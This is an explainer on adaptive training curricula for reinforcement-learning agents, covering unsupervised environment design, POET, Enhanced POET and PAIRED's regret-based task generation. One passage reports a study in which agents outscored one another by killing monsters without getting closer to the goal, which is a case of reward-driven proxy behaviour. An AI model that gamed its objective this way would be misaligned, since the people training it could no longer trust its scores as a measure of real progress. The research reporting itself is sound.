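# Adapting the training tasks of reinforcement-learning agents to their competence

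## What does it mean to fit training tasks to an agent's competence?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. In most projects, people choose the training tasks beforehand and don't change them. Some systems instead generate or select tasks during training, based on what the program can do at that moment. The resulting sequence of tasks is called an adaptive curriculum. Researchers have built such curricula for simulated robots, for agents that navigate mazes, and more recently for language models that practise mathematics and programming.

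### Agents, tasks and task distributions

A maze can illustrate most of the ideas. The learning program, or agent, stands on a grid and has to reach a goal square. At each step it observes only the squares near it, then turns or moves. Its policy is the rule for choosing an action based on what it has observed so far. In modern systems a neural network computes that choice, and training adjusts the network's weights. A rollout is one attempt from start to end.

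Reward is the number the environment gives the agent after each action, here 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Return is the sum of the rewards over a rollout. Most algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying a reward received after t steps by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, reaching the goal after 20 steps gives a return of about 0.82, and after 100 steps about 0.37, so shorter routes have a higher return. Without discounting, every rollout's return is either 0 or 1, and the expected return is the probability of success. The task's solve rate, p, is the fraction of rollouts in which the current agent succeeds, and it estimates that probability.

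The maze's free parameters are its walls, start and goal. Setting all of them gives one task, which is a fully specified environment with its goal and reward. Many papers say "level" instead, and Jiang's doctoral thesis, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), uses the two words as synonyms. A ten-by-ten grid on which any square may hold a wall allows more than 10^33 tasks. An agent can't train on them all, so training needs a task distribution, which gives the probability of drawing each task at a given moment.

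The simplest choice is domain randomisation, in which a program places the walls, start and goal at random, regardless of what the agent has learned. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) describes this method and adaptive ones in a single formal framework. It defines unsupervised environment design (UED) as automatically choosing an environment's free parameters to produce training tasks for the current agent. Any solution is a function from a policy to a probability distribution over parameter settings. Domain randomisation is a constant function, giving the same distribution for every policy, whereas the distribution given by an adaptive curriculum changes as the policy does.

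### Why a fixed distribution wastes training

Suppose domain randomisation produces a batch of 100 mazes. The agent always solves 60 of them, because the goal is a few open squares away. It never solves another 30. It solves the remaining 10 on only some attempts. Ten rollouts on each maze make 1,000 in all.

Many common algorithms compare the return of each rollout with a baseline, roughly the expected return on that task. They make the actions in above-baseline rollouts more likely and those in below-baseline rollouts less likely. On a trivial maze, all ten rollouts return 1, and on a maze the agent can't solve, all ten return 0. In both cases every return equals the average, so 900 of the 1,000 rollouts contribute almost nothing to the update. On a maze that the agent solves four times in ten, the successes are 0.6 above the average and the failures 0.4 below, so the update favors the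 actions in the successful rollouts. The same applies to much of the training of language models. According to *SETA* (2026), a system that trains agents to work in a computer terminal, methods in the style of GRPO (an algorithm that grades each attempt against other attempts at the same problem) need rewards that vary within the group.

The useful share also moves. Say that in 20 of the 30 unsolved mazes walls cut the goal off completely, while the other 10 merely have long routes. If the agent solves each in-between maze half the time, a typical batch might develop like this:

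| Point in training | Always solved | Sometimes solved | Never solved | Average solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 60 | 10 | 30 | 65% |
| Later | 70 | 4 | 26 | 72% |
| Late | 80 | 0 | 20 | 80% |

The average improves with every row, but the share of mazes the agent can still learn from falls from 10% to 4% to zero. Even solving all 80 of 80 solvable mazes doesn't imply that the agent can handle mazes in general. Dennis and colleagues pointed out that blocks placed uniformly at random seldom line up into walls, so an agent trained this way rarely encounters anything like a real labyrinth.

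*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in language models. Each model answered every problem several times, and the researchers recorded the share of problems on which the answers did not all earn the same reward. This is equivalent to the useful share of the maze batch. As a model improved at sorting lists of numbers, problems that had been too hard became learnable and learnable ones became too easy. With a fixed range of difficulty, training either ran out of useful problems early or progressed slowly because too few problems suited the model. Adjusting the range as the model improved kept the useful share highest and gave better accuracy. The training procedure discards problems with uniform rewards and draws replacements, so a lower useful share requires more computation. For example, filling a batch with 100 useful mazes takes about 1,000 candidates when the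 share is 10%, and 2,500 when it is 4%.

Tasks that are too easy or too hard can still provide some signal. When rewards are discounted, an agent that always solves a maze can still learn a shorter route, and some practice on old tasks protects against forgetting. Agents can also learn from failures. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists hindsight relabelling among the standard techniques. If the agent misses the goal and ends up in another square, training treats that square as if it had been the goal, so the agent learns from the attempt as a success.

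Still, an agent needs a great deal of experience to learn directly from tasks far beyond its competence. Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, explained that the experience random exploration needs grows exponentially with the number of steps to a reward. In a maze with 20 two-way junctions where one wrong turn ends the attempt, random choices succeed about once in a million rollouts. An agent that has learned from smaller mazes to take the first 15 junctions correctly, and guesses at the rest, succeeds about once in 32, which is often enough to learn from. This depends on skill carrying over from one task to similar ones. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, explicitly assumed that a policy trained on some goals can at least occasionally reach nearby goals. Where that assumption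 fails, ordering the tasks well helps very little.

Methods differ in where they draw the line between tasks that are too easy and tasks that are too hard. Florensa and colleagues, who trained simulated robots to reach positions in space, kept goals with a solve rate between 0.1 and 0.9. The lower bound was meant to give the agent enough reward to learn from, and the upper bound to stop training from returning to a few mastered goals. Any lower bound below 0.25 and any upper bound above 0.75 gave basically the same result. For language models, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the most informative problems at solve rates of roughly 30–70%, while *SETA* already treats anything above 50% as easy. These sources agree on favoring the middle of the range, and the exact bounds look more like a matter of tuning. Other methods replace the bounds with a continuous score such as learnability,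 p(1−p), where p is the solve rate. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) adopted this score in *No Regrets* after finding that leading curriculum methods still spent much of their training on environments the agent had mastered.

### The adaptive loop

Papers in this field speak of a teacher, the process that proposes or selects tasks, and a student, the agent that trains on them. The teacher may be a second neural network or a few lines of arithmetic. Either way the two go round much the same loop:

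1. The teacher proposes candidate tasks, for instance a few hundred mazes.
2. The student attempts each candidate several times, which gives an estimate of its solve rate or of some other measure of performance.
3. The teacher scores the candidates, or filters out those that look too easy or too hard.
4. The student trains on what remains, and its policy changes.
5. The loop starts again, because the old scores describe a student that no longer exists.

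*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) trained agents in XLand, a huge family of games in simulated three-dimensional worlds. It chose training tasks by comparing the agent with a control policy that acted at random, using ten rollouts of each. It accepted a task only if the agent seldom scored high, the agent usually beat the random policy by some margin, and the random policy did badly. The second condition excluded tasks that were too hard, since an agent that cannot outdo random movement is probably not affecting its reward. The thresholds also evolved during training, because a definition of "too hard" that helps a beginner may stall an expert. In an early-training experiment, agents trained with the full method earned some reward on 84% of the held-out test tasks after 16 billion steps, while agents trained without the task filter did so on markedly fewer.

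Testing takes more computation than any other step in the loop, and ten rollouts give only a rough estimate of a task's solve rate. A filter that requires at least one success in ten attempts will discard, by chance, about 35% of tasks with a true solve rate of 0.1. More rollouts would help, but they take computation away from training. Florensa and colleagues avoided the separate test by reusing the previous round of training rollouts to label their goals, but the resulting scores lag slightly behind the student's current competence.

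### Selecting, adjusting or writing tasks

One way to propose a task is to select it from a fixed pool, as the teacher did in work by Matiisen and colleagues. In one experiment the pool held five kinds of maze in the video game Minecraft, from a single room with a target up to four rooms with lava and walls between them. The teacher estimated the slope of the student's learning curve on each kind and more often chose those where performance was changing fastest, whether rising or falling, because a falling curve meant that the student was forgetting. Training on the hardest mazes alone produced no progress, an even mix of all five produced slow progress, and the automatic curriculum roughly matched one that the researchers had tuned by hand. However, the researchers found an even mix surprisingly efficient on an arithmetic task in which the lengths of two numbers varied separately. A fixed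 pool also limits what the student can learn, since a student that has mastered every task in the pool has nothing left to learn from it.

A teacher that changes task parameters can go further. Zeng and colleagues wrote 400 small programs, each of which generates problems of one type at any chosen difficulty. In the sorting program, difficulty sets the length of the list. Training starts at the lowest level, and the top level rises by one whenever the model correctly answers at least 90% of the problems at the current top level. The program draws problems evenly from a window of levels that ends with the current top level, so the easiest levels eventually drop out. This works only if higher levels are harder, and the researchers designed each program so that being able to solve its harder problems includes being able to solve its easier ones. The lists can grow without limit, but the program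 can produce only lists to sort, just as a maze generator that can place only walls will never produce a locked door.

*SETA* writes new tasks from old ones. If the agent solves a terminal task more than half the time, the system adds constraints, edge cases or steps that depend on each other. If the agent solves it sometimes but no more than half the time, the system changes the setting or the skills required and keeps the difficulty about the same. If the agent never gets beyond partial success, the system removes steps. This approach can produce a far wider range of tasks than a maze generator, but it can also make more kinds of mistakes. A short path-finding program can confirm that a maze has a route to the goal, but a task written in ordinary language may contradict itself or come with a checker that rewards a wrong answer. These systems therefore need a validity gate, which is a check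 that decides which generated tasks may enter training.

### Early precursors

The goal of having a machine set its own tasks predates most of these systems. *POWERPLAY* (Schmidhuber, 2011) searches jointly for a new task that the current solver fails and a modified solver that succeeds on both that task and every earlier one. Much of the effort may go into showing that the modified solver can still solve the earlier tasks.

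Several other precursors date from 2017. Matiisen and colleagues used simple rules to choose the next task based on learning progress, the recent change in performance on a task. They traced this idea to work by Schmidhuber in 1991. Florensa and colleagues trained a neural network to generate goals of intermediate difficulty, so that the teacher no longer had to find them by chance. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, by Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, one policy, "Alice", set a task by carrying it out, and a second policy, "Bob", then had to repeat or undo it. Alice's reward was the time Bob took minus the time Alice took, or zero if that was negative, which favours the simplest tasks that Bob cannot yet do.

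In *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, Brant and Stanley (2017) evolved mazes and maze-solving neural networks side by side, without a difficulty score. A maze could reproduce if at least one network solved it, and a network could reproduce if it solved at least one maze. The mazes grew more complex within a single run. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) identified two weaknesses in this rule. It doesn't reward a network for improving on a maze it has already solved. It also deletes any maze that no current network can solve, even if a little training would enable one to solve it. Their algorithm, POET, keeps such tasks and trains agents on them.

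## How does POET evolve environments and agents together?

POET trains many agents at once, each paired with one environment and trained only there. It keeps adding environments by altering old ones, and it periodically replaces a pair's agent with a copy of another pair's agent that scores better in that environment. In the 2019 experiments by Wang and colleagues, the environments were obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker. Each run began with a single pair, made up of flat ground and a neural network with random weights.

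### The walker and its courses

The walker has a motor at each hip and knee and moves from left to right through a two-dimensional world. Its policy is a small network with two hidden layers of 40 units, which takes in 24 numbers (ten distance readings of the terrain, plus the walker's posture, speed and joint positions) and sets the four motors. The walker is rewarded mainly for distance covered, with small penalties for tilting its body and using the motors hard. A fall subtracts 100 points and ends the rollout. Wang and colleagues counted a course as solved when the walker reached the far end with a score of at least 230, which requires it to walk reasonably efficiently as well as stay upright.

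A short list of numbers describes each course: the ranges of stump heights, gap widths, and step heights, the number of steps in a staircase, and the roughness of the ground. The program draws the size of each obstacle from its range. It also stores the random seed, the number that determines the draw, so that it generates the same course every time.

### One stump course, from mutation to solution

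POET makes new courses by changing old ones that its agents already handle well. At regular intervals, it finds every course-agent pair in which the agent scores at least 200, a little below the threshold for solving the course. It picks parents at random from these pairs and copies the parents' course parameters with small changes until it has 512 children. For example, once the agent on flat ground reaches 200, a child of that course may gain stumps. Their heights initially range from 0 to 0.4, and each later mutation can move either end of that range up or down by 0.2.

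Each child environment starts with a copy of its parent's agent. POET discards the child as too hard if that agent scores below 50, and as too easy if it scores above 300. For example, if the flat-ground agent often trips on the stumps and scores 120, the course passes this filter even though no agent has solved it yet. Minimal criterion coevolution would have deleted it. The filter only accepts or rejects courses and doesn't search for the hardest possible one. Dharna, Summers and colleagues (2022) therefore rejected, in *Watts*, Dennis and colleagues' description of POET as a minimax method, one that looks for the tasks on which the agent does worst.

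POET then ranks the surviving children by novelty. The novelty of a course is the average distance between its list of parameters and those of its five nearest neighbours, among all courses that are or once were in the population. The first stump course ranks higher because it is unlike anything admitted before. (The main text of the paper describes admitting the lowest-scoring children first, while its pseudocode ranks them by novelty.) Next, POET tests the agents from all the existing pairs on the child and pairs it with the best of them. It then applies the 50–300 filter again, because an agent from elsewhere may find the course trivial.

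Once the stump course is in the population, its agent trains on it by evolution strategies (ES). POET makes 512 copies of the network, adds different random noise to the weights of each, and runs every copy on the course. It then shifts the original weights towards the noise that went with high scores:

θ_new = θ + α · (1/(nσ)) · Σ E(θ + σε_i) · ε_i

Here θ is the weights, ε_i the noise added to copy i, σ the size of the noise, n the number of copies, E the score on the course, and α the learning rate. If copies that lift their feet higher get further, the weights move toward those of these copies. The update doesn't require knowing which individual action led to the reward.

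After a few hundred of these steps, the agent might score 200, and the stump course can then have children. One of them may have stumps up to 0.6 high. The course counts as solved when the agent scores 230. Going from 0.4 to 2.4, the stump height that Wang and colleagues required for their hardest category, takes at least ten more mutations along a line of descent. The population holds at most 20 pairs. When a new pair would exceed that limit, POET removes the oldest pair, whether or not its agent has solved the course.

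### Transfer between pairs

POET also regularly tests whether agents would do better on other courses. For each course, it scores the agents from all the other pairs twice, once as they are and once after a single training step on that course. If the best of these candidates scores higher than the course's current agent, a copy of it replaces that agent. With 20 pairs, one round of tests takes 20 × 19 = 380 extra training steps.

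POET spends computation on transferring agents between environments because nobody can tell in advance which skill will matter where. Wang and colleagues use the term "stepping stones" for tasks and solutions that later lead to others, and one of their runs contains a clear example. An agent on flat ground had learned to shuffle forward on its knees without fully standing up. At iteration 400, POET created a variant of the flat course with small stumps, and the variant's agent started with this kneeling gait. It kept stumbling, and over several hundred iterations it learned to stand up and jump over the stumps. At iteration 1,175, a copy of this agent moved back to the flat course, replaced the kneeling agent and continued to improve. Given 3,000 iterations, the kneeling gait scored 309 and the standing gait 349. When the researchers turned transfer off and trained the kneeling agent on flat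 ground for 3,000 iterations, its gait hardly changed.

So a harder task corrected a bad habit on an easier one, the reverse of what a curriculum normally does. It is harder to say how often this happens. POET made about 19,000 replacement attempts in each of three runs. In each attempt, it tested all the incoming candidates for one course, and between 49% and 54% of attempts brought in a new agent. That figure probably overstates how often transfer helps, because scores vary from rollout to rollout and the best of 38 candidates will sometimes beat the current agent by luck.

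The number of replacements can even be a misleading measure of progress. In *Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula*, Dharna, Hoover and colleagues (2022) studied PINSKY, a version of POET for a simple video game in which the agent carries a key to a door while monsters chase it. When agents were rewarded for killing monsters as well as for winning, they replaced one another more often than when they were rewarded for winning alone. Yet the system solved fewer of its levels, 62% against 83% and 90% in the runs with a single door. With the added reward, an agent could outscore another by killing more monsters without getting any closer to the door.

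A control experiment gives better evidence that transfer matters. Wang and colleagues ran POET three more times with transfer turned off. They called a course extremely challenging if its stumps went up to at least 2.4, its gaps to at least 6 and its roughness to at least 4.5. All the normal runs solved such courses, but none of the runs without transfer did. The runs without transfer also skipped the extra training steps in the transfer tests, so a difference in computation may explain part of the result. *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning* (Nasir, Beukman and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result with a modified POET whose agents' networks could grow. The versions with no transfer or random transfer did so poorly that the researchers stopped them early.

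Transfers between different types of level may be the important ones, though they are less common. Dharna and colleagues sorted PINSKY's levels into types by features such as the number of monsters and the distance to the key, and found that most transfers took place between levels of the same type. Yet they report that in runs with the solvability check, between 39% and 75% of solved levels required a transfer from another type. The caption of their table defines these percentages differently, as the chance that a level was solved given such a transfer. The experiment also did not block transfers between types while allowing the others. The result therefore suggests that training on one type of level helps agents solve another, but it is weaker evidence than the runs with no transfer at all provide for the value of transfer in general.

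### Can simpler training reach the same courses?

Wang and colleagues first checked whether ES could solve POET's courses without a curriculum. They chose three courses that POET had created and solved, one with wide gaps, one with very rough ground and one with high stumps. They trained five agents from scratch on each course for up to 16,000 steps. The best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, far below the threshold of 230. The agents learned to walk up to the first serious obstacle and stop. In one case the walker lowered a foot into the gap and balanced there until time ran out. Because an agent loses 100 points for falling, standing still scores better than most attempts at crossing, and small changes to the weights don't produce a successful crossing.

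A tougher comparison trained the agent on a curriculum that led directly to the target course. Training began on flat ground, and the course became slightly harder whenever the agent scored 200. Each obstacle parameter then either stayed the same or moved one mutation step towards its value in the target. Each attempt had as many training steps as POET had spent on the target and its line of ancestors, including transfers. The researchers made five attempts on each of 18 targets. Agents trained this way often solved targets that met just one of the three criteria for height, width and roughness, but failed on those that met two or three.

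One explanation is that an agent trained along a single path can't escape a bad gait. If it learns to kneel on flat ground, it takes that gait into every later course, and no agent from a different branch can replace it. The kneeling walker fits this explanation, although the experiment doesn't isolate this cause. The fixed path also raises difficulty by its own simple rule, and a better-designed path might have taken the agent further.

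### Enhanced POET

*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) changed both the transfer test and the way the program draws its courses. To replace a course's current agent, a candidate now has to beat the highest of that agent's five latest scores, first as it is and again after one training step on the new course. Candidates that fail the first comparison skip the training step, which saves computation. On the original kind of course, the share of attempts that ended in a replacement fell from about 50% to 22%. POET still created and solved the same range of courses, with about 80% of the computation, so more than half of the earlier replacements had apparently been unnecessary. Removing the training step altogether worked badly, so some skills seem to need a small adjustment before they help on a new course.

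The 2019 courses could combine only a few types of obstacle, each with a maximum size. Enhanced POET instead generates the terrain with a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small neural network that takes each horizontal position x and outputs the height of the ground there. The first CPPNs have no hidden nodes and tend to produce flat or sloping ground. The NEAT algorithm then mutates their weights and adds nodes and connections. Each node applies a function such as a sine or a square. A sine node alone produces regular hills, but if a square node comes before it, the hills get closer together as x grows. Because the network can keep growing, it can in principle describe any landscape at any level of detail.

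A CPPN has no fixed list of parameters to compare, so the 2020 version uses a measure called PATA-EC, which bases a course's novelty on how the agents rank on it. A later system, LLM-POET, uses a language model to generate the environments, according to the survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026).

| | POET (2019) | Enhanced POET (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Courses | Ranges for a few obstacle types | Ground drawn by a CPPN |
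| Active pairs | 20 | 40 |
| Iterations in a run | Up to 25,200 | 60,000 |
| A candidate agent must beat | The current agent's score, before or after one training step | The best of its five latest scores, before and after one training step |
| Cost of a run | About 10 days on 256 processor cores | About 12 days on 750 processor cores |

The 2020 paper also repeated, on a larger scale, the comparison between POET and simpler training. From each of five POET runs, the researchers took one course solved in the first 10% of the run, one from the middle and one from the last 10%, each time choosing the course with the lowest initial score. They tried to solve these 15 targets directly with ES and with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. They then tried both algorithms with a curriculum that began with flat ground and raised the whole landscape to its full height in steps of 2%.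 They ran each of these four methods five times on each target, for a total of 300 runs. Each run had the same amount of simulated time as POET had spent on the target, its ancestors and the transfers into them.

The controls could solve early targets, but they did significantly worse than POET on the middle ones, and none solved a late one. Adding PPO to the controls rules out the possibility that the 2019 result only reflected a weakness of ES. Within POET, ES solved the courses it had failed to solve alone.

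### Targets chosen after the fact

Every target in these comparisons was a course that POET had already solved, so POET's success rate was 100% by construction. Suppose two methods each solve a random tenth of all hard courses. If the targets are chosen from the courses one method solved, that method will score 100% and the other about 10%. Wang and colleagues acknowledged this problem in 2019. They explained that they chose targets after the run because an open-ended algorithm isn't designed to do well on any particular target, so some analysis can only be done on what the run produces.

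That is a fair reason, and selection alone is unlikely to explain why every control failed on every late target. But the selection does narrow the conclusion. The experiments show that POET reached courses that these methods, with these budgets, could not. They don't show that POET is the better choice for someone who has a specific hard course in mind, and the 2019 paper says that POET can't guarantee reaching one. A fairer test of that would fix a set of hard courses beforehand and count how many each method solves. The budgets also limit the conclusion, because they covered only the target's own line of descent, while someone who wants one particular solution has to run the whole population. The control without transfer largely avoids the selection problem, since both versions of POET could create their own courses and the researchers judged them by the same criteria.

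The number of independent runs is also small. The 2019 targets came from three runs, and courses from the same run share ancestors and agents, so the 18 targets provide less evidence than 18 independent trials would. Each target has only one POET agent to compare with five attempts by the control. Computing time is the obvious obstacle to doing more runs. Ten days on 256 cores is about 61,000 core-hours, and 12 days on 750 cores is 216,000. Nasir and colleagues, whose runs took between 50,000 and 200,000 CPU-hours each, completed only two runs per method.

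### Moving POET to other tasks

Dharna and colleagues rebuilt POET in their *Watts* software and saw similar walkers and terrain, though they had adapted much of the code from the original. They also found that the score filter can fail when policies are trained with no randomness in their actions. The agent on flat ground soon scored above the filter's upper limit there, but near or below the lower limit on anything more complicated. Almost every child was therefore too easy or too hard, and POET stopped adding difficult courses. Using policies with some randomness restored the normal behaviour.

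Mazes caused a more basic problem, because filtering new tasks requires partial scores to distinguish a task that is slightly too hard from one that is hopeless. A walker that gets halfway along a course earns part of the score, but an agent that gets halfway through a maze earns nothing. Dharna and colleagues gave a reward between 0 and 1 for reaching the goal, higher for faster solutions, and admitted mazes on which the parent's agent scored between 0.1 and 0.9. After 10,000 iterations, only about one child maze in 800 had passed, and nearly all the others had failed because they were too hard.

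PINSKY avoids this problem by checking whether a level is playable. A level is too easy if an agent acting at random can win it, and too hard if a planning program that simulates possible moves cannot. When Dharna and colleagues removed this check, the levels became much more alike, and the share solved fell from 83–90% to 61% with one door and from 29% to 10% with several. They ran each version without the check only once, and some of those levels may have been impossible. Pairing tasks with agents therefore carries over to other domains, but the filter has to suit the reward. The learning algorithm is easier to replace. *Open-Ended Learning Strategies for Learning Complex Locomotion Skills* (2022) combined Enhanced POET with SAC, another reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train a six-legged walker, and reported a more balanced and efficient gait than with Enhanced POET alone.

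### Many specialists

A successful POET run ends with a collection of agents, each suited to its own course. In the 2020 experiments, Wang and colleagues tested the agents from the first 80 courses of one run on all 80. Agents did poorly on courses created much later than their own, as expected, but they also had limited success on earlier ones. No agent could solve most of the courses, and PINSKY didn't produce an agent that could solve all its levels. Anyone using such a collection on a new course therefore has to find out which agent to use.

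Agents can still solve some courses they weren't trained on. When Nasir and colleagues tested agents on 60 courses produced by rival methods, the agents from their best version left only 10% unsolved. Agents from late in a run also coped better with unfamiliar landscapes than agents from early in the run. But POET has no step that rewards an agent for doing well across courses. In 2019 Wang and colleagues suggested adding one by building compound environments whose score combines the scores from several courses.

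The alternative is to train a single agent on all the environments, as ACCEL does. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) reports that ACCEL's agents solved 12% of extremely challenging courses, with a new course sampled for each attempt, and had low success rates on six courses rebuilt from POET's published results. Jiang cautioned that the two methods faced different problems. A POET agent practised on one fixed layout for each setting of the parameters, while ACCEL's agents met a new layout every time.

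## How does PAIRED use regret to propose hard but solvable tasks?

POET uses hand-set score limits to reject courses that are too easy or too hard. Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED), which Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses a second agent instead. A neural network builds a task, two agents attempt it, and the network's reward is the difference between their returns. The reward is zero if neither agent can solve the task or if both solve it equally well.

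### Environments with free parameters

Researchers usually model a task in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A POMDP specifies the possible states and actions, how each action changes the state, what the agent observes, which rewards it receives and how much to discount later rewards. Dennis and colleagues added a set of free parameters, Θ, and called the result an underspecified POMDP, or UPOMDP. Fixing these parameters, such as the positions of a maze's walls, start and goal, gives an ordinary POMDP. The parameters can also change at each time step, so they can represent pushes on a robot during a rollout.

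A teacher, which maps the student's policy to a task distribution, then has the form

Λ: Π → Δ(Θ^T)

where Π is the set of policies, T is the number of time steps, and Δ(Θ^T) is the set of probability distributions over sequences of parameter settings.

Each Λ also ranks policies by their expected return on the tasks that Λ assigns to them. Dennis and colleagues proved that, in a finite environment, almost every reasonable ranking corresponds to some Λ. The main condition is that a policy must rank above another if its worst result is better than the other's best. Choosing a teacher is therefore closely related to what decision theorists call decision under ignorance, or choosing without knowing how likely the possible situations are.

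### Average, worst case and regret

Domain randomisation corresponds to a rule, dating back to Laplace, that treats all tasks as equally likely and picks the policy with the best average return. Wald's rule, maximin, picks the policy with the best worst-case return. Savage's rule, minimax regret, picks the policy whose largest regret over all tasks is smallest. Regret is the best return achievable on a task minus the return the policy gets.

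Dennis and colleagues gave two small examples in which the older rules choose badly. In one, policy A scores 0 on both of two tasks, while policy B scores 100 on the first and −1 on the second. Maximin picks A because its worst score is 0 and B's is −1. But A's regret on the first task is 100, while B's largest regret is 1, so minimax regret picks B.

The other example has five tasks, and any score of 75 or more counts as success. A steady policy scores 75 on every task. Each of five specialists scores 100 on four tasks and 0 on the remaining one, which is different for each specialist. Each specialist averages 80, so each ranks above the steady policy under the averaging rule, even though only the steady policy succeeds on every task. The five specialists' scores on any one task also average 80, so at least one specialist has a weighted average above 75 whatever fixed probabilities the tasks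 are given. The steady policy's largest regret is 25 and each specialist's is 100, so the steady policy is the minimax regret choice.

### Why a worst-case teacher builds impossible mazes

A teacher that follows the worst-case rule receives the negative of the student's return as its reward. In a maze where returns run from 0 to 1, the teacher's highest possible reward is 0, and the surest way to get it is to wall off the goal. Every rollout then returns 0, so the student has nothing to learn from and the teacher cannot increase its reward by changing the design. In the 2020 experiments, students trained by a worst-case teacher did not learn to solve longer mazes than students trained with domain randomisation.

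Regret removes this incentive because the best achievable return in a sealed maze is 0, so every policy's regret there is also 0. But calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best achievable return on each task. A path-finding program can compute this for a maze, but nobody has an equivalent for most environments. PAIRED trains a second agent to estimate the best achievable return.

### Three networks and their rewards

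The protagonist is the agent that the researchers want to train. The antagonist is the second agent, and the adversary is the teacher, which builds tasks for both. In the maze experiments, the adversary worked on a grid with 169 free squares. It placed the start, then the goal, then up to 50 walls one at a time. It saw the unfinished maze and a set of random numbers, which allowed it to vary its designs. Both agents then attempted the finished maze several times, and Dennis and colleagues estimated the regret as

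regret ≈ best antagonist return − mean protagonist return

For example, suppose the antagonist's four rollouts return 0, 0.7, 0.8 and 0, and the protagonist's return 0, 0, 0.4 and 0. The estimate is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. Using the antagonist's best rollout makes sense in a maze, because a single success proves that a return of 0.8 is possible. If neither agent has found the best route, the estimate will be too low. In a task that involves luck, the estimate may be too high, because the best rollout may have been lucky.

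The adversary's reward is this estimate. In the published algorithm, the antagonist receives it too, and the protagonist receives its negative. Each agent's reward therefore depends partly on the other's performance, which it can neither observe nor control. Dennis and colleagues found that agents learned to solve more complex mazes when the protagonist and antagonist trained on the ordinary maze reward and only the adversary trained on regret. But for their tests on unfamiliar mazes, the best settings had all three train on regret.

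### Four mazes

The agents in these experiments received 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed) for reaching the goal and 0 for failing. With 250 steps allowed, a return of 0.9 means reaching the goal in about 28 steps, and 0.5 means about 139. Suppose the adversary can choose between four mazes:

| Maze | Antagonist's best return | Protagonist's mean return | PAIRED adversary earns | Worst-case teacher earns |
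|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Hard | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The PAIRED adversary gets the most reward for the moderate maze. A worst-case teacher gets the same reward for the hard maze as for the impossible one, so its reward doesn't distinguish a task worth learning from an impossible task.

The protagonist never solves the hard maze, but the adversary gets less reward for it than for the moderate one because the antagonist needs more steps to solve it. Dennis and colleagues therefore argued that regret can favour the easiest task that the antagonist solves and the protagonist doesn't. The argument depends on the bonus for speed. If every success were worth exactly 1, and the protagonist solved the moderate maze once in four attempts, the adversary's reward for that maze would be 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.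 Its reward for the hard maze would be 1 as soon as the antagonist had solved it once, so the adversary would propose the hard maze before the protagonist had mastered the moderate one.

With the speed bonus, the curriculum advances without anyone adjusting a threshold. Once the protagonist averages 0.7 on the moderate maze, regret there is only 0.1, and the hard maze, with a regret of 0.5, becomes the adversary's best choice.

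### What the theorems guarantee

Dennis and colleagues proved that minimax regret picks a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, under three assumptions:

- Every outcome is clearly a success or a failure, and the worst success is better than the best failure.
- The gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread of returns among successes, and larger than the spread among failures.
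- Some single policy succeeds on every task that any policy can solve.

The proof compares each policy's regret with the gap between success and failure returns. A policy that succeeds on every solvable task has regret no larger than the spread of returns within successes or within failures, which is smaller than the gap. A policy that fails a solvable task has regret at least as large as the gap, so minimax regret never picks it.

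The maze reward in the 2020 experiments doesn't meet the second assumption. Successes earn between 0.1 and almost 1, a spread of about 0.9, but the gap between the worst success and a failure is only 0.1. For example, one policy might solve every maze but lose 0.5 on one of them by taking extra steps, while another is perfect except that it fails one long maze whose best return is 0.4. Minimax regret ranks the second policy higher because its largest regret is 0.4 rather than 0.5. A reward of 1 for every success would meet the assumption, but it would remove the speed bonus that keeps the adversary from skipping to harder mazes.

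Another theorem shows that the protagonist's policy is a minimax regret policy under two conditions. PAIRED's three networks must be at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. The antagonist and adversary must also be jointly playing their best response to the protagonist, so that they couldn't gain even by changing together. They then act as a single player whose gains are exactly the protagonist's losses. In such a two-player game, the equilibrium strategy minimises the largest possible loss, which here is the protagonist's regret.

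Without that coordination, the guarantee is weaker. At any Nash equilibrium, the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every task, because it could always copy the antagonist to bring the regret to zero, and the adversary would choose any task that still gave positive regret. But if the antagonist performs poorly, the protagonist can match it and still perform poorly. If neither agent can solve long mazes, the measured regret on them is zero, so the adversary gets no reward for building them.

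Dennis and colleagues tried to strengthen the antagonist by giving the role to whichever agent in a small population did best on each maze. The adversary was therefore no longer paired with a fixed antagonist. Agents trained this way did worse than those from ordinary PAIRED, but still did better on the difficult test mazes than agents from domain randomisation or worst-case training. That fits the theorem's emphasis on coordination, but the experiments covered only mazes.

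### Why training may not reach an equilibrium

Both theorems describe an end state, but neither shows that training reaches it. Suppose the adversary finds that the protagonist handles left turns badly. The protagonist practises left turns and gets worse at right turns, so the adversary switches to those, and this cycle could repeat indefinitely. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) reports a mild oscillation of this kind in mazes. The adversary's reward fell as the protagonist adapted, then rose when the adversary found new designs on which the antagonist outperformed the protagonist.

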